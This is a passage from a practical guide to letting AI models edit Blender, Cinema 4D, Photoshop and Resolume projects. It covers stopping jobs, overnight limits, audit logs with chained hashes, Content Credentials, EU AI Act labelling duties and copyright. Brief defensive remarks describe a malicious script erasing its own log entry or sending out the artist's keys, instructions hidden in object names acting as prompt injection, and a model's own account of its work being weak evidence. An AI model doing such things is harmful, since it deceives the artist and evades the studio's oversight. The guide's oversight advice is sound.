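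Work already sent outside the application can also continue. A render farm will finish the frames it has received, and an outside service may complete and charge for a 3D model the agent ordered. Within Blender, a script can leave a timer that runs again later. To be certain that local edits stop, the artist can close Blender without saving, or force it to quit if it has frozen. This discards everything the script hasn't already saved.

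After any stop, the project may be half changed. The artist should run the structural comparison or return to the last numbered version before letting the model continue. Continuing without doing either is risky, because the model may have no record of how far the last script got.

A live show needs different rules. With the Resolume connector that Anthropic announced, the performer has no copy to inspect before the audience sees the result. If the model makes a mistake, stopping it in a way that turns the screen black could be worse than the mistake. The performer should have a button on a physical controller that brings up a prepared clip without going through the model, and should rehearse using it while the model is in the middle of a change.

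The connector should also be allowed to do less during a show than in the studio. Letting it switch between prepared clips or change the speed of an effect is fairly safe if the performer can override it at once. Opening another project, changing the output screens or deleting clips should wait until after the performance. The performer needs to know what happens if the internet connection fails halfway through a request, and can test this in rehearsal by disconnecting the network.

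Nobody is there to stop an unattended overnight job, so its limits have to be set beforehand. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with interactive access, a turn timed out after an hour. The system then saved Blender's state and resumed the same session, up to five times. A studio may prefer to end the job when a turn times out and let a person decide in the morning whether to continue.

A long run isn't a sign of progress. In the video-editing test by Gupta and colleagues, running time had almost no relation to success. MiniMax M3 averaged one hour and 45 minutes per object when it could choose its own views, but produced the worst shapes of the seven models. An overnight job should therefore have limits on time, spending and failed attempts, and stop as soon as one of the fixed rules fails.

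Approval prompts don't work overnight either, because the first one would leave the job waiting until morning. The artist should make every choice during the day and give the job only actions that need no further approval. For the apartment, `reduce.py` can run overnight because it doesn't use a language model and writes to a new folder. The renaming should run during working hours, with the artist at the screen. If the artist also wants overnight renders, the script should first render one frame at full quality, compare it with the approved frame, and render the rest only if the difference is within the limit.

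## Keeping a record of what the model did

Comparing a project before and after a job can show that an armchair has changed, but not which request changed it or who approved it. Those details require an audit log, which is kept outside the conversation and records the model's requests and the software's actions. The artist usually has to assemble this log from several sources because no single program handles the whole job.

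### What the record has to contain

A useful record answers these questions about each change:

- Who asked for it, and in what words?
- Which model, client, connector and application were involved, and in which versions?
- Which tool did the model call, and with what inputs?
- Who or what approved the call?
- What changed in the project?
- Which files did the job read or write?

The record should include version numbers because an update can change a connector's tools. It should also show who or what gave approval, since software sometimes does this instead of a person, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Files that the job read but didn't change should be listed too, because a script can copy a private document without changing the scene.

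### The records that already exist

| Record | What it usually contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | The request, the model's replies, and often the tool calls and results | Edits by hand, and code that another program sent straight to the add-on |
| Client's log | Connections, errors and sometimes the messages to each server | Changes in the scene, and calls from other clients |
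| Connector's log | The calls or code that the connector received | The request behind them, and usually the approval |
| Undo history | Recent changes to the open document | The model's part in them, and everything once the program closes |
| File metadata | The program that saved the file, the date and sometimes an author | Most individual changes |

The transcript is the easiest of these to read, but it's a poor archive. The user can delete it, the provider may remove it after a set period, and some clients shorten long conversations. It also mixes the tool calls with the model's account of its work, and that account is weak evidence of what the model did.

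Photoshop can record more than most programs. Adobe's *Content Credentials* lists a history log with its own preferences, separate from the History panel. Photoshop can write this log to the image's metadata or to a text file, and the user can choose how much detail to include. Adobe designed the log for people working by hand, so it probably won't contain the model's name or the request.

### Two logs for Cinema 4D

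With Maxon's built-in server, Cinema 4D writes the assistant's commands to a local audit log, according to Moltenbrey. A user can check how complete the log is by asking the assistant for one small change with a typed tool and another with `exec_python`, then opening the log. For each call, it should contain the full inputs, the result and the time. The user should also check where Cinema 4D stores the log and whether it ever deletes old entries.

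The independent mcp-cinema4d keeps a narrower log. Its developers explain on Claude Code Marketplaces that the plug-in writes the code from every `exec_python` call to `cinema4d_mcp_bridge.log` in the computer's temporary folder. They don't promise to log calls to the other 71 tools. Since `exec_python` is off by default, a user with the standard settings could delete half a scene through `remove_entity` and find no record of it in the log.

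The plug-in also never starts a new log file or archives the old one. The developers tell users to prune the file by hand if it grows too large. But it is just as likely to be deleted, because operating systems and clean-up programs often empty temporary folders. A studio that needs the log should copy it to the job's folder at the end of each session.

The developers call the log "append-only", meaning that the plug-in only adds entries to it. This doesn't stop other programs from editing the file, so a malicious script run through `exec_python` could erase its own record.

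### Calls and effects

A log of calls can be complete and still leave the artist guessing. This line hides every object in the apartment from the final render, while leaving them all visible in the working view:

```python
for obj in bpy.context.scene.objects: obj.hide_render = True
```

The log would contain one short call for 400 changes to the scene. Anyone who reads Python can work out what happened here, because the line affects everything. The furniture script is harder to reconstruct because it selects objects whose names start with `BG-`, so its effect depends on the names at that moment. In the fault described at the start, where the script stopped at a lamp and then ran again, a log of calls would show an error followed by a success, but not which 70 pieces got two modifiers.

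A log of effects fills that gap by listing each object with its old and new values. The artist can get most of this information by running the `describe` function from the structural comparison on the versions saved before and after each batch. A studio still needs the log of calls as well, because a script that reads the artist's keys and sends them to a web address changes nothing in the scene, and only the code in that log reveals the theft.

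### A log entry for the apartment

This entry covers the seventh list of 40 names. All the values are invented, and the hashes show only their first four characters.

```json
{
  "entry": 7,
  "time": "2026-12-03T14:22:08Z",
  "requested_by": "artist_02",
  "request": "Rename every object to match what it is.",
  "model": "Claude Opus 5.5",
  "client": "Claude Desktop 3.1",
  "connector": "mcp-for-blender, server 2.4, add-on 2.4",
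  "application": "Blender 5.1",
  "tool": "execute_blender_code",
  "input": {"file": "calls/07.py", "sha256": "a41c..."},
  "approved_by": "artist_02, list 7 of 10",
  "result": "ok",
  "before": {"file": "apartment_work_06.blend", "sha256": "7be2..."},
  "after": {"file": "apartment_work_07.blend", "sha256": "c093..."},
  "other_files_changed": [],
  "objects_changed": 40,
  "changes": {"file": "changes/07.json", "sha256": "e5d8..."},
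  "previous_entry": "58fd..."
}
```

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256 is a common method, and changing a single byte of the file changes the code. If `apartment_work_06.blend` still has the hash in the log, it's the same file that the model worked on. A different hash doesn't prove that anything visible changed, because Blender can write slightly different bytes when it saves the same scene twice. The hashes cover only what is on disk, so the artist has to save a version before and after each list.

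Suppose that a month later a supervisor notices flat facets on the armchair nearest the camera. The artist can trace the fault in four steps:

1. Search the change files for the chair's current name, `BG-armchair_04`. It appears in entry 7, which renamed it from `Cube.231`, and in entry 11, the overnight run of `reduce.py`.
2. Compare the hash of the script in entry 11 with that of the approved version. They match, and the script added one modifier to each background piece, as intended.
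3. Open list 7. It already contains the wrong `BG-` name, and the artist approved it.
4. Open `apartment_work_06.blend`, after checking its hash, and look at the other objects in list 7 for the same mistake.

The artist then only has to rename the chair and delete its modifier, without restoring an old version of the scene. The trace also shows that the approval step needs attention, because rewriting `reduce.py` wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

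For ten lists, the artist can save each approved script by hand and fill in the rest of the record with a short program. A studio that does this work every week should have its own server write the record, since a typed renaming tool already receives the old and new names as data.

### Tampering, retention and confidential names

The `previous_entry` field makes later changes to the log easier to detect. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits entry 7, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 8. These functions calculate a file's hash and add an entry:

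```python
import hashlib, json

def file_hash(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()

def add_entry(log_path, entry, previous_hash):
    entry["previous_entry"] = previous_hash
    line = json.dumps(entry)
    with open(log_path, "a", encoding="utf-8") as log:
        log.write(line + "\n")
    return hashlib.sha256(line.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
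```

`add_entry` returns the hash that the next entry needs. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every hash, so the last hash should go somewhere that person can't change, such as an email to the producer at the end of the day. The log should be outside the virtual machine or user account in which the model's code runs. None of this proves that the entries were true when the program wrote them.

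A full log is confidential because it can contain character names, folder paths, the text of every request and any service key that a script included. Leaving out the code would make the log safer to share but much less useful, so a studio should keep the full version with the project, under the same access rules, and make a shorter one for outsiders. A studio in the EU also has to treat the log as personal data because it records what named employees did and when.

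The change files also preserve any instruction hidden in an object's old name, so asking a model to summarise the logs carries the same prompt injection risk as the original job.

The log should last at least as long as the snapshot, because the hashes are of little use without the files. Starting a new log for each job makes it easy to delete everything on the date the contract sets.

### What Content Credentials record

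Content Credentials are meant for people outside the studio. They are signed information attached to a picture, video or other media file, in a format defined by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature lets software detect whether someone has altered the information. It doesn't prevent the information from being removed, which can happen when a website strips metadata from uploads.

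According to Adobe, a credential always includes the name of the app or device that recorded it. The creator can add a name and social media accounts, previews of other files used in the work, and the general types of edits made, such as colour, exposure or cropping. Adobe advises people to trust this information only as far as they trust the app or device that recorded it.

Photoshop users have to turn on Content Credentials and can choose which details to share, according to Adobe's *Secure your image's attribution and history data with Content Credentials*. Adobe recommends enabling the feature for all new and saved documents so that the history includes every edit. Adobe automatically applies credentials to material made with its image generator Firefly or the Firefly APIs, according to its *Content Credentials overview*.

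A credential is a poor substitute for an audit log. An entry for "colour" doesn't record the layer, the old value, the request or the person who approved the change, and the creator may have left out the edit history. An audit log, however, doesn't help a viewer tell whether a photograph is genuine.

Adobe does not appear to have confirmed whether Photoshop's credentials identify edits made through an outside model. The local MCP integrations that Adobe previewed in November have not shipped, so the question is still open for those. Unofficial connectors already exist, including one by Chambers, whose example jobs include renaming and cleaning up Photoshop layers. If such a connector crops a picture through Photoshop's ordinary commands, the credential will probably list a crop without mentioning the model. A designer can check by enabling credentials on a scrap image, asking the model to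 crop it, exporting the result and opening it in a credential viewer.

### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark or label some AI content. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed other parts of the Act but did not change that date. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that this grace period has expired.

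The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, supplies an AI system under its own name and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. A deployer, such as a studio, uses the system professionally and must visibly label deep fakes. It must also label some published text on matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest that most of the work described so far needs no mark:

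| What the model does | Does the provider have to mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Renames an object or writes a script | No, single words and source code are outside the rule |
| Reduces the detail of a 3D mesh | No, the rule doesn't cover the mesh itself |
| Renders an existing scene | Probably not, since the guidelines exclude a rendered frame that involves only simple data processing |
| Makes a small colour correction or crop | No, this is standard editing |
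| Translates the text on a poster | Probably not, since the guidelines exempt translations |
| Removes a logo or a person from a photograph | Yes, if this changes the meaning |
| Generates a new picture for a layer | Yes, in the final output |

For film, animation, games and advertising, the Commission expects marks only on the final output, so intermediate versions that stay inside the production process don't need them.

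Some connector jobs are harder to classify. If a model designs a complete photorealistic room in Python, Blender's ordinary renderer produces the frame, but the model's code specifies everything in it. The exclusion for rendered frames may not apply, because designing a room is more than simple data processing. The guidelines do cover an agent whose action produces a picture that people will see, but it is less clear how the model's provider should mark a file that Blender or Photoshop saves on the user's disk.

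Developers of an open-source connector probably have no marking duty. The Commission exempts free and open-source components that are not AI systems themselves, and a program that only passes messages to Blender seems to fit that description.

A studio's duty to disclose its use of AI depends on what the audience will believe. An AI-generated background in a feature film is unlikely to count as a deep fake, but a de-aged actor does. In an obviously creative work, the studio can disclose the deep fake in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing. Advertising needs more care: if the apartment scene is for a furniture shop and a model makes the sofa look better than the one on sale, the picture may be a deep fake that needs a visible label as well as the provider's machine-readable mark. The duty falls on the company in charge of using the AI, and its employees and freelancers are not separate deployers.

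If an agent contacts people, its provider should also design it to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This applies to the agent in Adobe's example, which posts the finished posters in Slack.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two. Content made before 2 August doesn't need a mark or a deep-fake label added afterwards.

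The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers the translations. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice, finalised on 10 June, and use it to demonstrate compliance, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

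Article 50 doesn't require a studio to keep an audit log. Even providers don't have to preserve a full history of how a file was made and changed.

### Showing human authorship

In the United States, copyright protects only what a human author contributed. In its March 2023 registration guidance, the US Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to describe the human contribution. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to be the author of the output. A person can still have rights in creative changes to that output, or in how they select and arrange it. Using AI as an assisting tool also doesn't remove protection from the person's own work. Other countries apply different tests, so a studio should check the rules where it expects to enforce its rights.

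Using a model to design an apartment's furniture or compose a shot, unlike using it to rename 400 objects, raises a serious question about who created the work. An audit log that contains only requests and tool calls could then weaken the artist's claim to authorship, because it records the model's work in detail and omits the artist's. The record should also include sketches, rejected versions and the numbered files saved after manual edits.

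### Contract terms and good practice

A contract can require much more than the law, as with Netflix's disclosure and approval rules, described earlier. The film industry's security rules require vendors to log their use of AI applications, so a studio whose client enforces them must keep a log under its contract. Neither set of rules depends on whether Article 50 applies to the finished picture.

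Union agreements can add disclosure terms. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, for example, required companies to tell writers if material they were given was AI-generated. That contract ran until May 2026, so anyone working under a guild agreement needs the current text. This term covers scripts, but agreements for performers or animators may cover work that passes through a connector.

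When neither the law nor a contract requires a record, keeping one is still good practice, and the level of detail can match the risk. A freelancer tidying a personal scene may need only the numbered files and the approved lists. For the apartment job, the studio should keep the full log and prepare a one-page extract for the client. The extract can name the model and provider, describe the two kinds of change and give the number of objects affected, without including any names from the unreleased scene.
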